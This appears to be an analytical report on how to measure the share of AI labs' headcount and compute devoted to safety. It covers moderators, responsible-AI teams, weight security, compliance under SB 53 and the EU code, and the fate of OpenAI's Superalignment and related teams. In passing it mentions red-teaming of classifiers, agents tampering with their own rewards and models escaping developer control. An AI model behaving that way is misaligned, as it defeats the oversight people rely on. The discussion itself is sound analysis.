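Online platforms have long hired outside firms to do much of their moderation. There seems to be no public count of the outsourced moderators who work for AI labs, and an employee headcount would miss them. If the lab with 1,000 employees also used 200 outsourced moderators, its combined safety share would be 10% counting only employees but 25% with the moderators included (300 out of 1,200).

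Even 25% could be misleading if the imaginary lab also used contractors to write and rate answers for training. If 800 contractors rated answers and counted as product staff, the safety share would fall from 25% to 15%. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* gives a sense of how much work contractors do. The filters were off for those chats for about eleven months, until April 2026, so a published figure for classifier overhead may not apply to all of a company's traffic.

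Headcount also overstates occasional work. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack an early version of its classifiers, and Sharma and colleagues estimated that they spent about 4,720 hours on it, which is less than two and a half years of full-time work for one person. Counting full-time equivalents would avoid treating each participant as a full-time member of staff.

Some of the people who do moderation are not visible among a lab's own staff. Anthropic's web search relies on an outside provider, which uses its own staff and computers to block illegal pages at Anthropic's direction. The cost may be included in the price of the search service and not listed separately.

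European disclosure rules may eventually help analysts count moderators. OpenAI says the Digital Services Act requires reports on both the automated tools and the human resources used for moderation. But these reports cover services in the EU, and Anthropic's covers only some features of Claude.ai. An analyst who wanted a worldwide figure would still have to ask a company how many moderators its suppliers employ and how much of their time it buys.

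## Responsible-AI teams and catastrophic-risk teams

Responsible-AI teams work on bias, fairness, privacy, transparency and representational harm, such as when an image generator draws every nurse as a woman. Catastrophic-risk teams try to prevent mass-casualty misuse of AI and loss of control over it. A company with a large fairness department can report a much higher safety share if it counts both kinds of team.

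People who use a broad definition disagree about whether AI safety is part of responsible AI or the other way around. Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026), a chapter of the university's yearly AI Index, lists safety as one of 14 dimensions of responsible AI, alongside fairness, privacy and environmental sustainability. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) instead treats work on bias and privacy as part of AI safety. It uses the term "Catastrophic Conception" for the narrower view that safety is mainly about catastrophes from future systems.

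### Methods in common

Responsible-AI and catastrophic-risk teams use many of the same tools. *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* (Kasirzadeh, 2025) calls for compulsory robustness testing and model cards (short documents describing a model and its limits) for any AI system that could affect people's safety or rights. The two teams could share most of the software for robustness testing. A responsible-AI team testing for fairness might change the name on a job application to see whether the model's decision changes, while a catastrophic-risk team might reword a request for nerve agent instructions to see whether the model still refuses.

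The causes of the harms overlap too. Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out that language models produce hate speech and bomb-making instructions because both were in the pretraining text. A lab could filter out both in one pass over the data and would then have a single compute bill to classify.

Anthropic's method of training a model on written principles is another tool that both kinds of team share. Valenzuela and Harding (2024), in *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety*, describe a project in which about 1,000 Americans voted on principles and proposed new ones. The model trained on the public's principles performed as well as one trained on Anthropic's own and was slightly less biased on the BBQ test. The training uses the same compute whether a principle is about stereotypes or weapons.

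An auditor therefore needs three categories. Let *R* be work that addresses only present social harms, *C* work that addresses only catastrophic risks, and *B* work that serves both. Then

*broad total = R + C + B*

*narrow total = between C and C + B*

In a lab of 1,000 research staff, with 40 in *R*, 20 in *C* and 30 in *B*, the broad share is 9% and the narrow share is between 2% and 5%.

Adding up figures from separate teams can also count shared work twice. Stanford HAI found 1,521 responsible-AI papers at six leading conferences in 2025, but the totals for the four subtopics add up to 1,756 because some papers belong to more than one subtopic.

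### Counting harms to people now

When a biased face-recognition system leads police to arrest the wrong person, it has made that person less safe in the ordinary sense of the word. A company that excludes work that might prevent such arrests from its count of safety resources implies that this harm is a different, and perhaps lesser, kind of problem.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini give the fullest defence of a broad definition. They say a research project belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. This is a purpose test, and they argue for it on two grounds:

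- It explains what holds the field together. Research on robustness, interpretability and human feedback mostly uses today's models and has no special connection to catastrophe, so a definition based on catastrophe would exclude much of what everyone already calls safety research.
- It should lead to less harm. A field that ranks projects by how much harm they would prevent will probably do better than one that rules out a whole class of harms in advance.

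They also describe two papers that report similar experiments on current models, but only one presents the results as a lesson about future systems. The narrow definition counts only that paper as safety research. A team could therefore meet the definition by adding a paragraph about superintelligence to its compute request, without changing its experiments.

Seth Lazar, a philosopher, and Alondra Nelson, who led work on the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, made a more political argument in *Science* in 2023. They wrote that, without checks, people use advanced digital technology to gain power and money at the expense of human rights, social justice and democracy. Albergotti (2024), in *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’*, quotes their conclusion: "Making advanced AI safe means understanding and mitigating risks to those values, too." Lazar, in *Advocating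 for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science*, describes the article as a case against a narrow technical approach. On this view, a model's danger depends partly on who uses it and what they stand to gain, so researchers who study only the model will miss some of the risk.

Technical safety research offers a further argument. Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell proved that, under mild assumptions, optimising for only some of the things a person cares about eventually makes that person arbitrarily badly off, because the process keeps sacrificing whatever the measure leaves out. At the Stanford workshop, Hadfield-Menell applied the result to a group of people who each care about something different. If the developers of a recommender system ignore one person's concern, that person ends up worse off than before, rather than just missing the benefits. Some of the audience replied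 that the proof treats the concerns as independent, which they may not be in real systems.

*AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) provides the best evidence about how researchers use the term. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched two databases of mainly peer-reviewed research for AI papers that used words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align". They added influential papers by following citations, then read and filtered the results, leaving 383. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, such as mislabelled training data. The smallest covered undesirable behaviour, including agents that tamper with their own rewards, and contained the few papers on existential risk. Kasirzadeh says about two thirds of all the papers proposed or tested a practical remedy.

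This shows that academic AI safety research is much broader than the public debate about extinction, but the method favoured that result. Searching for "robust" brings in many papers on ordinary classifiers, although the researchers dropped any without a clear safety motive. They also left out online forums and most preprints, where people worried about catastrophic risks publish much of their work, and ended the search in November 2023. They acknowledge these limits. A count of papers also can't show how a frontier lab divides its staff or chips.

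### Keeping severe risks visible

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about extinction from AI, told Albergotti that stopping AI from killing everyone and making sure banks' AI systems lend fairly are different projects and need different names. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute also preferred precise terms, so that someone worried about deepfakes would say "deepfakes". Albergotti agreed and compared a broad definition of AI safety to making the US workplace-safety regulator also responsible for discrimination, retraining and carbon emissions. He worried that political fights over diversity in image generators would weaken support for work on preventing biological weapons.

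When measuring the share of a lab's resources that goes to safety, the incentives behind each kind of work matter more than the teams' names. The speaker in the talk *Sociotechnical AI safety* describes existential safety as a common good, which companies don't have enough reason to pay for. Companies face more outside pressure to work on fairness and privacy, since customers complain and regulators impose fines. In Stanford HAI's survey of businesses, 60% said the EU's data protection law had influenced their responsible-AI decisions. If a company expands its privacy work to satisfy that law, a safety total that combines both kinds of work rises even if nobody does more work on severe risks.

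The combined total can rise even when a lab cuts its catastrophic-risk staff. For example, a lab with 1,000 employees might have 60 people doing responsible-AI work and 20 working on catastrophic risks. If those numbers are 80 and 10 a year later, and the lab is the same size, the combined safety share has risen from 8% to 9%, while the share for catastrophic risks has fallen from 2% to 1%.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply to the related worry that a broad field would neglect catastrophes. They say that work on catastrophic risks would lose only its automatic priority, and would still come first if it prevented the most harm, though they suspect it wouldn't. But comparing the two kinds of work on their merits requires knowing how much a lab already spends on each, which a merged total doesn't show. The broad definition is therefore a good reason to include both in a report, but the report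 should also give a separate figure for each.

Hadfield-Menell's argument also supports reporting the two kinds of work separately. A safety share is an incomplete measure, and a company trying to raise it will tend to neglect whatever it leaves out. A share that counts only catastrophic-risk work leaves out work on present harms. A share that combines the two doesn't show how much of each the company does, so the company could raise it with whichever kind is cheapest or most useful to the business.

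Some of the dispute is about motives. Yudkowsky suspects that researchers who scorn extinction risk are broadening the definition of safety to undermine work on that risk. Nelson says that foundational safety work always used a broad definition and that the UK government's AI Safety Institute tried to narrow it. Neither claim helps an auditor decide what to count, because a definition can be useful whatever its supporters' motives.

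Harding and Kirk-Giannini also recommend that labs stop having separate "ethics" and "safety" teams. That could help researchers share methods, but a lab could then no longer separate the two kinds of work by team and would need records for each project instead.

### Microsoft and Meta in 2023

Microsoft's ethics and society team helped product designers apply the company's AI principles. Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams* reports that the team had about 30 engineers, designers and philosophers at its largest, in 2020. A reorganisation in October 2022 left about seven, and most of the others moved elsewhere in the company. Microsoft eliminated the team in March 2023. In one of its last projects, the team wrote a memo to warn that Bing Image Creator could threaten artists' livelihoods by copying their styles. Employees said Microsoft launched the tool in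 test countries without adopting the team's remedies, such as blocking prompts that named living artists. Microsoft said it had modified the tool to address the team's concerns.

Microsoft kept its Office of Responsible AI, which writes the company's rules, and said it had increased the number of people responsible for applying its principles across product teams. Meyer (2023), in *Microsoft’s A.I. ethics layoffs send a worrying signal*, still saw the layoffs as a bad sign.

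Meta formed its Responsible AI team in 2019 to look for problems such as training data that wasn't diverse enough, according to Startup Daily. Meta (2022) announced that its responsible-AI organisation would join the Social Impact team. In November 2023, Meta dispersed the team. Some members had already lost their jobs that year, according to TechTarget's *Possible reasons for Meta disbanding its responsible AI team*. Most of the rest went to generative AI and some to AI infrastructure, according to *Meta moves members of its Responsible AI team* (2023), a Reuters report in the Financial Express. Meta said they would continue to work on preventing harm from AI, but the report gives no headcount.

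| | Broad definition, by team | Broad definition, by task | Catastrophic-risk safety only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's team, 2020 to March 2023 | About 30, then 7, then 0 | Depends on what the transferred staff did next | Probably 0 throughout |
| Meta's team, November 2023 | The whole team, then 0 | Little change, if Meta's statement is accurate | Probably 0 before and after |

The last column is an inference from the work these teams were known for. If that inference is right, an analyst who counted only catastrophic-risk staff would have missed both closures.

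The middle column is the hardest to fill in. An analyst quoted by TechTarget saw some logic in moving ethics staff closer to engineers, since each group could learn about the other's goals and constraints. But an ethics specialist who moves to a product team may soon spend most of the week on product work. There was good reason to expect this at Microsoft, where the executive who announced the 2022 reorganisation said the company's leaders wanted to get OpenAI's models to customers very quickly.

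### What the companies report now

Microsoft still uses responsible AI as a broad category. Its *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) describes a red-teaming alliance with 18 universities, policies for sensitive conversations between people and AI, training to help older adults avoid AI-enabled fraud, and better performance in neglected languages. The online version, *Responsible AI Transparency Report*, organises the work under six principles, one of which covers both reliability and safety.

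A count of catastrophic-risk work might include the alliance, depending on what the universities test, but not the fraud training. The language work would be hard to place even under a broad definition, because it is fairer to people who speak those languages but also makes the model more capable and gives it more potential customers.

Google's model card for Gemini 3 Pro similarly covers both the model's tone and its dangerous capabilities. Albergotti reports that Google moved 90% of its Responsible Innovation team, an AI ethics group, into Trust and Safety. An auditor who reported trust and safety separately would have counted those people on a different line after the move, even if their work stayed the same.

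### The AI Index's business survey

Stanford HAI and the consultancy McKinsey surveyed business leaders in many industries and regions, though not in China, about responsible AI. They scored companies' maturity from 1, for having developed basic practices, to 4, for having comprehensive practices in full operation. The average score rose from 2.0 in 2024 to 2.3 in 2025, and the share of companies with no responsible-AI policies fell from 24% to 11%. A company can improve on both measures by writing rules, without assigning anyone to safety research.

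The survey also asked which risks companies considered relevant and which they were actively reducing.

| Risk | Considered relevant, 2025 | Actively mitigated, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Inaccuracy | 74% | 71% |
| Cybersecurity | 72% | 61% |
| Personal privacy | 54% | 44% |
| Autonomous or unintended actions | 44% | 29% |
| Equity and fairness | 30% | 22% |
| National security | 12% | 6% |
| Physical safety | 7% | 5% |

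These answers make sense for companies that mostly use AI made by someone else. A retailer with a customer-service chatbot has good reason to worry about wrong answers but very little reason to test whether the underlying model could help make a biological weapon. The lab that trained the model has to test for that, so the retailer's priorities are a poor guide to the lab's.

The chapter's highlights also report that AI-specific governance roles "grew 17%" in 2025, which is easy to misread. In the survey results, the share of companies giving such roles primary responsibility for AI governance rose from 14% to 17%, which doesn't measure how many people they hired.

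The spending figures come closest to a safety share. Of companies with revenue of at least $30 billion, 41% planned to spend at least $25 million on responsible AI, and 22% planned to spend at least $50 million. For a company with exactly $30 billion in revenue, $50 million is about 0.17% of revenue. But the survey's examples of this spending include hiring specialists, buying technical systems and paying for legal services, much of which a frontier lab might class as compliance. The top band is also too low to be useful for a lab. Anthropic used 6% of its research compute for safety in one week of July 2026. If it had used the same share of its $4.1 billion research compute budget in 2025, the safety compute alone would have cost about $246 million.

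Stanford HAI also found that developers of frontier models rarely publish results on standard responsible-AI benchmarks. Of seven leading models, only Claude Opus 4.5 had results for more than two of the nine benchmarks. Stanford HAI notes that labs also run internal tests that they don't report in this form. The nine benchmarks include both the bias test BBQ and the weapons-knowledge test WMDP, so a lab that published only its bias results would get the same credit as one that published only its weapons results.

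## Security, legal, compliance and policy staff

The business survey's examples of responsible-AI spending included legal services. Frontier labs also employ lawyers, as well as security, compliance and policy staff. Some of their work makes a model less likely to cause serious harm, but much of the rest is work any large company needs. An auditor would therefore overstate a lab's safety work by counting these departments in full and understate it by leaving them out.

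### Model weights and payroll data

The main reason to count weight security as safety work is that a thief can run a stolen model without the company's safeguards. METR compared 12 companies' safety policies and found commitments to secure model weights in all except Naver's. Only three of the nine common elements it identified were more widespread.

Most developers treat weight security as part of managing severe risks, which is useful evidence that it counts as safety work. But an auditor shouldn't count everything on METR's list. All 12 policies also include plans for updating the policy itself, which does much less to protect anyone than securing the weights.

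Companies also have a commercial reason to guard their weights, which are expensive to produce. Magic, which develops coding models, gives the safety reason in its policy but also mentions protecting other "resource-intensive outputs" of training. Anyone who counts only additional work would have to exclude the security a company would have paid for anyway.

Protecting payroll data keeps criminals from stealing and using employees' bank details, but it is ordinary corporate security because no AI model causes that harm.

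One team usually protects both model weights and ordinary company data because an attacker can reach them in the same way. Someone who steals an employee's password might use it to look for salaries or for model weights. Cohere's policy describes a single set of controls, including multifactor login and monitoring of staff devices, that protects its models, systems and sensitive data. Unreleased weights get stricter limits on internal access, but most of the other controls protect everything.

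Some security work is easier to classify because few companies would do it to protect ordinary data such as payroll records. Microsoft expects that models at its highest risk level will probably need tamper-resistant workstations and physical limits on how fast data can leave the networks that hold the weights. Because a large model's weights are an enormous file, a slow connection gives defenders more time to notice a theft.

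### Dividing the time of a 150-person team

Suppose a lab has 150 security staff, and the head of security reports that they spend 40% of their time on model weights. The lab could then count

*150 × 0.4 = 60 full-time equivalents*

In a lab of 1,000 people, this would add 6 percentage points to safety's share of headcount, compared with 15 if the whole team counted.

The 40% depends on what the lab does with shared work. Imagine that the team's time is equivalent to 30 people working only on weights, 30 working only on payroll, offices and other ordinary security, and 90 working on controls that protect everything. If the lab assigns a fraction *a* of the shared work to weights, then

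*staff counted = 30 + 90a*

| Treatment of shared work | *a* | Staff counted | Share of the team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave it all out | 0 | 30 | 20% |
| Count only what the lab wouldn't need if it had no weights | 1/3 | 60 | 40% |
| Divide it in the same ratio as the separate work | 1/2 | 75 | 50% |
| Count it all | 1 | 120 | 80% |

The second row assumes that a software company of the same size, with no models to protect, would need 60 people for the shared controls. The lab's other 30 are there because of the weights. This is probably the fairest method, although it requires estimating how many people the other company would need.

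Only the lab can supply the 40% figure. Payroll records show that 150 people work in security but not how they spend their time. The head of security could ask managers for estimates or have staff record their time for a few weeks. Both methods allow exaggeration, because an engineer who improves the login system can truthfully say that the work protects the model weights.

An auditor could check the figure by choosing working days at random and comparing the reported split with work tickets, code changes and interviews. If the auditor sampled 100 person-days and found that 40% of them went to weights, the estimate would be 40% plus or minus about 10 percentage points, or between 46 and 74 people. A sample of 400 would narrow the range to between 53 and 67. A larger sample wouldn't settle how to count shared work, so the lab should publish its rule for that along with the result.

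In the version of Anthropic's policy that METR studied, the company planned independent checks of its risk assessments, attacks by expert testers, and audits of a sample of its security controls. Those audits test whether the controls work, which matters more than how long people spent on them. But the auditors already have access to the security team and its records, so they might also be able to ask how the team spends its time during the same visits.

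### What SB 53 and the EU code require

Lawyers and compliance staff have more AI safety work than they used to because governments now require developers to document how they manage severe risks. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) places its strictest duties on companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

The European Commission describes the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI as a voluntary way to show compliance with the AI Act. The Act's duties are binding, and the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gives August 2, 2026 as the start of enforcement. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is the part of the code that covers severe risks.

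| Task | SB 53 | EU code |
|---|---|---|
| Safety policy | Publish it, review it every year and explain any major change within 30 days | Write one, keep it up to date and notify the EU's AI Office |
| Report on a new model | Summarise the risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators | Justify why the risks are acceptable, and include at least five random samples from each relevant evaluation |
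| Later reports | Summarise any assessment of risks from internal use, normally every three months | Update the report on the most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions |
| Incidents | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Report without undue delay, and analyse the cause |
| Staff | Provide an anonymous channel for concerns, and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it | Assign responsibility for managing risk at every level of the company |

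Some compliance work comes before any of this, such as deciding whether California's SB 53 covers a company and its models. The law firm ECJ's *California’s SB 53* recommends that legal, compliance and product teams decide this together. The decision concerns legal duties and does not itself make any model safer.

### Whether a required report is safety work

Much of the work behind a safety report happens outside the legal department. If a lab spends three months testing whether a model can help make a weapon, those hours already count as evaluation, and counting them again under compliance would inflate the numerator. Compliance then covers only the work of turning the results into a document that satisfies the law.

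There is a good case for counting some of that work, because writing a report can change a decision. The EU code requires a company to explain why it considers a model's risks acceptable and to describe the conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold. A lawyer who asks for the evidence behind one sentence may discover that nobody has run the relevant test. Incident reports can also help people outside the company. If a model gives someone dangerous help, a warning within 24 hours might reach the police in time to act.

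Other parts of the work are ordinary business tasks. SB 53 reports must include the company's website, the model's release date and the languages it supports. Companies may also remove trade secrets from the published version to keep them from competitors. A company can meet the reporting requirement with a system card, which it might have published even without the law.

The threat of a fine is unlikely to be a large company's only reason for writing a careful report. The maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, and Anthropic took in that much revenue about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. An analysis for the California State Assembly called the bill "very light-touch". However, a public finding that a company broke a safety law could cost it much more than the fine.

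This work is best divided into understanding risks and handling paperwork. Investigating an incident or writing the argument that a model is safe enough to release should count as safety work. Filing forms, removing trade secrets and working out whether the law applies should go on a separate compliance line.

This choice usually makes little difference to the total. Suppose a lab of 1,000 people has 40 legal and compliance staff, four of whom work full-time on SB 53 and the EU code. If those four spend half their time understanding risks, counting that half adds 0.2 percentage points to the safety share. Counting all of their time would add 0.4 points, and counting the whole department would add 4, although most of its members work on contracts, copyright claims and employment disputes.

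SB 53 also contains a legal test of who does safety work. Its whistleblower rules protect any employee "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". These incidents include some harmful thefts of model weights, so the rules probably cover security staff who guard the weights but not those who guard only payroll data.

Companies must tell these employees about their rights, either with a permanent workplace notice or with a yearly written notice that each employee acknowledges. A company that chose the yearly notice would have a list of names that an auditor could use. But a cautious company might send the notice to everyone, and the list wouldn't distinguish an engineer who helps with incident planning one day a month from someone who does it full time.

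The roles in the EU code are less useful for counting. The code suggests that a model's risks could be owned by people such as the head of research or the head of product. Their decisions matter a great deal for safety, but they spend most of their time building and selling AI. The code also requires senior management to oversee whether the people with these responsibilities have enough staff, money and computing power. A company that follows the code should therefore have some of the data needed to calculate the share of its resources that goes to safety, although the code doesn't require it to publish a total.

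A company that did publish one would have to be careful, because SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. An invented figure of 40% for weight security could break that rule. A rough estimate made in good faith probably wouldn't, because the law exempts honest statements that were reasonable in the circumstances.

### Policy work and Anthropic's leaked bill

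Policy staff do at least three kinds of work. They may study risks, for example by working out how a government should respond if a model escapes its developer's control. They may support laws meant to reduce those risks. They may also lobby for the company's interests, such as lower taxes or faster permits for data centres. Lobbying for lower taxes has no claim to be safety work. Research on risk has the best claim, because governments and other companies can use it whether or not a particular bill passes.

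Support for safety laws is harder to classify because people can disagree about whether a law would make anyone safer. In October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a bill under which independent evaluators would check labs' models and have to report an imminent risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. The department could ask a federal court to block a dangerous model, but no other agency or official could suspend one. The bill would also override some state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting.

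Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, presented the company's draft bill as safety policy. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes him explaining that federal policymakers had wanted to see Anthropic's published proposals as a bill. Cimino added that the draft didn't include everything Anthropic would like to become law.

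Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, thought the bill read like a victory for Anthropic's business interests over its safety concerns. He found it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in July. Anthropic's bill would let evaluators certify themselves, for example. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, warned that without licensing, evaluators would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price.

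The disagreement is partly about what to compare the draft with. It looks weak beside the FRONTIER Act. Compared with no new federal law, it would add duties for evaluators but remove some state protections. Mowshowitz considered the draft stronger than the FRONTIER Act in some ways and weaker in others, and was not convinced that it was better than passing nothing.

The thresholds in the draft show why the label is difficult. They would limit the government's power to block a model to risks involving more than $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people. California's SB 53 uses the same numbers to define the catastrophic risks that companies must plan for. The draft would also require the danger to be imminent, which SB 53's definition does not.

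Anthropic said the wording on state laws in its federal draft was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. Amodei accepted that the company could have handled the draft better, but also listed its support for SB 53 among its costly safety decisions. The federal draft would probably have overridden parts of SB 53. An auditor who counted the hours spent on both as safety work would credit Anthropic for helping to pass a state law and then for trying to replace part of it.

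That could still be reasonable if the federal rules were better, but an auditor shouldn't have to decide which AI laws are good before calculating a safety share. A lab could count its policy staff's research on risk in the numerator and report all its work on legislation separately, including its support for safety laws. Readers who think a particular bill is good could then add those hours themselves. The choice would hardly affect a share measured in compute, because drafting a bill uses very little compute.

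## Renamed teams and changing definitions inside companies

A lab's safety headcount can change without anyone joining or leaving. Managers may rename a team, spread its members across other departments, change which subjects it covers, or end the work. These events can look alike from outside, because in each case a familiar team disappears or changes size.

Suppose a lab of 1,000 employees has a Model Safety team of 40, all working full-time on testing and fixing models.

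| Event | Size of the team afterwards | People still doing the original work |
|---|---|---|
| The lab renames the team | 0 under the old name, 40 under the new one | 40 |
| The lab spreads the members across product teams | 0 | 40 at first, perhaps 25 a year later |
| The team's remit widens to include 30 content moderators | 70 | 40 |
| The team's remit narrows, and 15 people take their projects to another department | 25 | 40 |
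| The lab stops the work and moves everyone to product development | 0 | 0 |

An analyst searching for the Model Safety team by name would find nobody after the first, second or last of these events, although the work stopped in only one of them. When the team's remit widens, the analyst would instead overcount safety work, because the team's share of headcount rises from 4% to 7% but the lab does no more of the original work.

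Spreading a team out is the hardest event to judge because its effect may take months to appear. On the day of the move, all 40 people can truthfully say they still work on safety. A year later, some may have drifted into product work, and others may have left without being replaced, since no safety team has a vacancy to fill. The table's figure of 25 is only an illustration. To get a real figure, an analyst would have to find out what the same people were working on six months or a year after the move.

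### The Superalignment pledge

OpenAI is the best-documented case. Its *Introducing Superalignment* (July 5, 2023) announced a team that would try to work out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people. The team's leaders were Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of the company, and Jan Leike, who had helped lead the InstructGPT project.

Leike said most of OpenAI's previous alignment team had joined the new team, according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023). The launch was therefore partly a renaming, though with a narrower remit, since OpenAI described the new team's work as separate from its efforts to make current models safer and to reduce misuse and bias. Counting every member as new safety staff would have overstated how much OpenAI's safety staff had grown.

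The company also promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date", but this wording leaves open which compute, over what period and for which work.

Read literally, the promise covered a fixed amount, a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. That total may or may not have included chips OpenAI had ordered but not yet received. The South China Morning Post described the pledge as 20% of the computing power OpenAI "has secured over the next four years", which a reader could easily take to mean a share of a growing total.

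The schedule was just as unclear. A source familiar with the team, quoted in Kahn's *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (2024), said nobody told the team's members whether to expect 20% each year, 5% each year, or very little for three years and most of it in the fourth.

Suppose a company has secured 100 units of compute a year when it makes the promise. Its compute then doubles annually, so it uses 100 units in the first year, 200 in the second, 400 in the third and 800 in the fourth.

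| Reading of the pledge | Year 1 | Year 4 | Four-year total | Share of all compute used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of each year's compute | 20 | 160 | 300 | 20% |
| 20% of the original level each year | 20 | 20 | 80 | 5.3% |
| 5% of the original level each year | 5 | 5 | 20 | 1.3% |
| 1% of the original level for three years, then 17% | 1 | 17 | 20 | 1.3% |

The most demanding reading requires 15 times as much compute as the least demanding ones.

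OpenAI also left unclear which work counted toward the pledge. It dedicated the compute to "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment" and called the new team its main bet on basic research, but it expected many teams to contribute, including by scaling up new methods for deployment. OpenAI could arguably have counted chips that a product team used to apply one of those methods. The Superalignment team might therefore have received much less than 20% without the company breaking its promise.

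### What the team received

Kahn spoke to about half a dozen people familiar with the team, who said its compute never came close to the promised amount. OpenAI reassessed its compute budget every quarter, and researchers could ask for extra chips between reviews. The sources said the company's leaders routinely rejected the team's requests. Five of them said the problem got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire Sam Altman, the chief executive, who soon returned. Another said the team had been short of compute from the start. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment.

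A *New Yorker* investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz later quantified the shortfall. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) covered the investigation on April 6. The team received 1–2% of compute, according to a summary in daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*. The "1% or 2%" in Kahn's article is a separate figure from a hypothetical schedule, not an estimate of what the team received.

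How much compute the reported 1–2% represents also depends on the total it is a share of. If that total is everything OpenAI was using at the time, the figure may represent more chips than 1–2% of what the company had secured by July 2023. But it is low on almost any reading of the pledge. Even a fixed amount delivered in equal yearly instalments would have come to 5% of the July 2023 total each year. The figure would be consistent only with a schedule that left most of the compute until the end, and the team lasted about ten months.

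This is good evidence that the team didn't get what most readers of the announcement would have expected. It is weaker evidence about OpenAI's total spending on alignment, because other teams may have done relevant work. But to use that as a defence, OpenAI would have to say which projects it was counting and how much compute they used.

OpenAI's Superalignment team ended in May 2024, after Sutskever and Leike resigned. Leike wrote that his team had been "struggling for compute". OpenAI told the roughly 25 remaining members that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them across the company. The team's work may have stopped, since reassigning people doesn't guarantee that anyone continues their old projects.

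The company's idea of safety work was changing as well. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded to Leike by describing an approach that put much more emphasis on testing models under development than on theoretical ways to make future models safe. If researchers moved from theoretical work to testing, the number of safety staff could stay the same while research on superintelligence shrank.

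Departures had a more definite effect. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reported an estimate by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher, that the number of people working on the long-term risks of very powerful AI had fallen from about 30 to about 16 within several months. A reorganisation can't explain that fall, because these people had left the company. The estimate covers a different group from the 25 people on the Superalignment team, so the difference between the two numbers is meaningless.

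### OpenAI's later teams

In October 2024, OpenAI dissolved AGI Readiness, a policy team concerned with whether the company and the world were prepared for artificial general intelligence. A researcher who had worked closely with the team's leader, Miles Brundage, resigned soon afterwards, believing they could pursue safe and beneficial AI more effectively elsewhere. The researcher's work had included dangerous-capability evaluations and the governance of AI agents. Work that survives a reorganisation can still end when the people doing it leave afterwards.

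OpenAI had created a team called Mission Alignment a month earlier. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reports that the company closed it in early 2026, moved its seven employees to other teams and made its leader, Joshua Achiam, "chief futurist". A headcount based on team names would have shown a loss of seven alignment staff.

Counting OpenAI's Mission Alignment team as safety work would probably have been wrong, because its job was to promote the company's mission to make artificial general intelligence benefit everyone. dev.ua's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with delivering the company's mission to the world* quotes a spokesperson who called it a support unit. But one version of TechCrunch's *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team* described Achiam, who led it, as the former head of the Alignment team, and quoted the company's alignment research blog to explain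 the work. Gizmodo wrote that Mission Alignment seemed to be the successor to Superalignment. People apparently took a small communications team for the successor to a technical research programme because both had "alignment" in their names.

In July 2026, as head of safety systems Johannes Heidecke was leaving, OpenAI put its safety teams under Mia Glaese, who became vice president of research and safety. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, notes that this was the second such merger in less than two years. A new reporting line can change who settles a disagreement over a release date, even if headcount stays the same.

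OpenAI's Preparedness team assessed whether the company's models could cause catastrophes and designed ways to contain them. In August, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July and given subjects such as biology and cybersecurity to senior staff in existing teams. OpenAI denied disbanding the team and said its research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, its head of safety.

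These accounts overlap more than the headlines suggest. Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026) says that the division of responsibilities is not in dispute and that nobody appears to have lost a job. The Financial Times has not withdrawn its report, but in *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026), Engadget apologised for its own earlier version and said the only change was that Dylan Scandinaro no longer led the team.

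The Financial Times reported that OpenAI dispersed the team, while Engadget reported that the team lost only its leader. The number of people assessing catastrophic risks could be the same either way. The OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), an AI-generated database entry, records only the Financial Times version. An analyst who used it for a yearly count would enter a closure that OpenAI denies. It would be better to enter a range from zero to the team's previous size and note why.

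Several other safety leaders left OpenAI in 2026. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists Heidecke, Achiam, the head of ethics Chloé Bakalar, and Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams. Four departures may matter a great deal to the work, even though they hardly change the share of a large company's staff who work on safety. Kahn's sources said that Sutskever had been the only member of the Superalignment team with enough influence to argue successfully for its compute.

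### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

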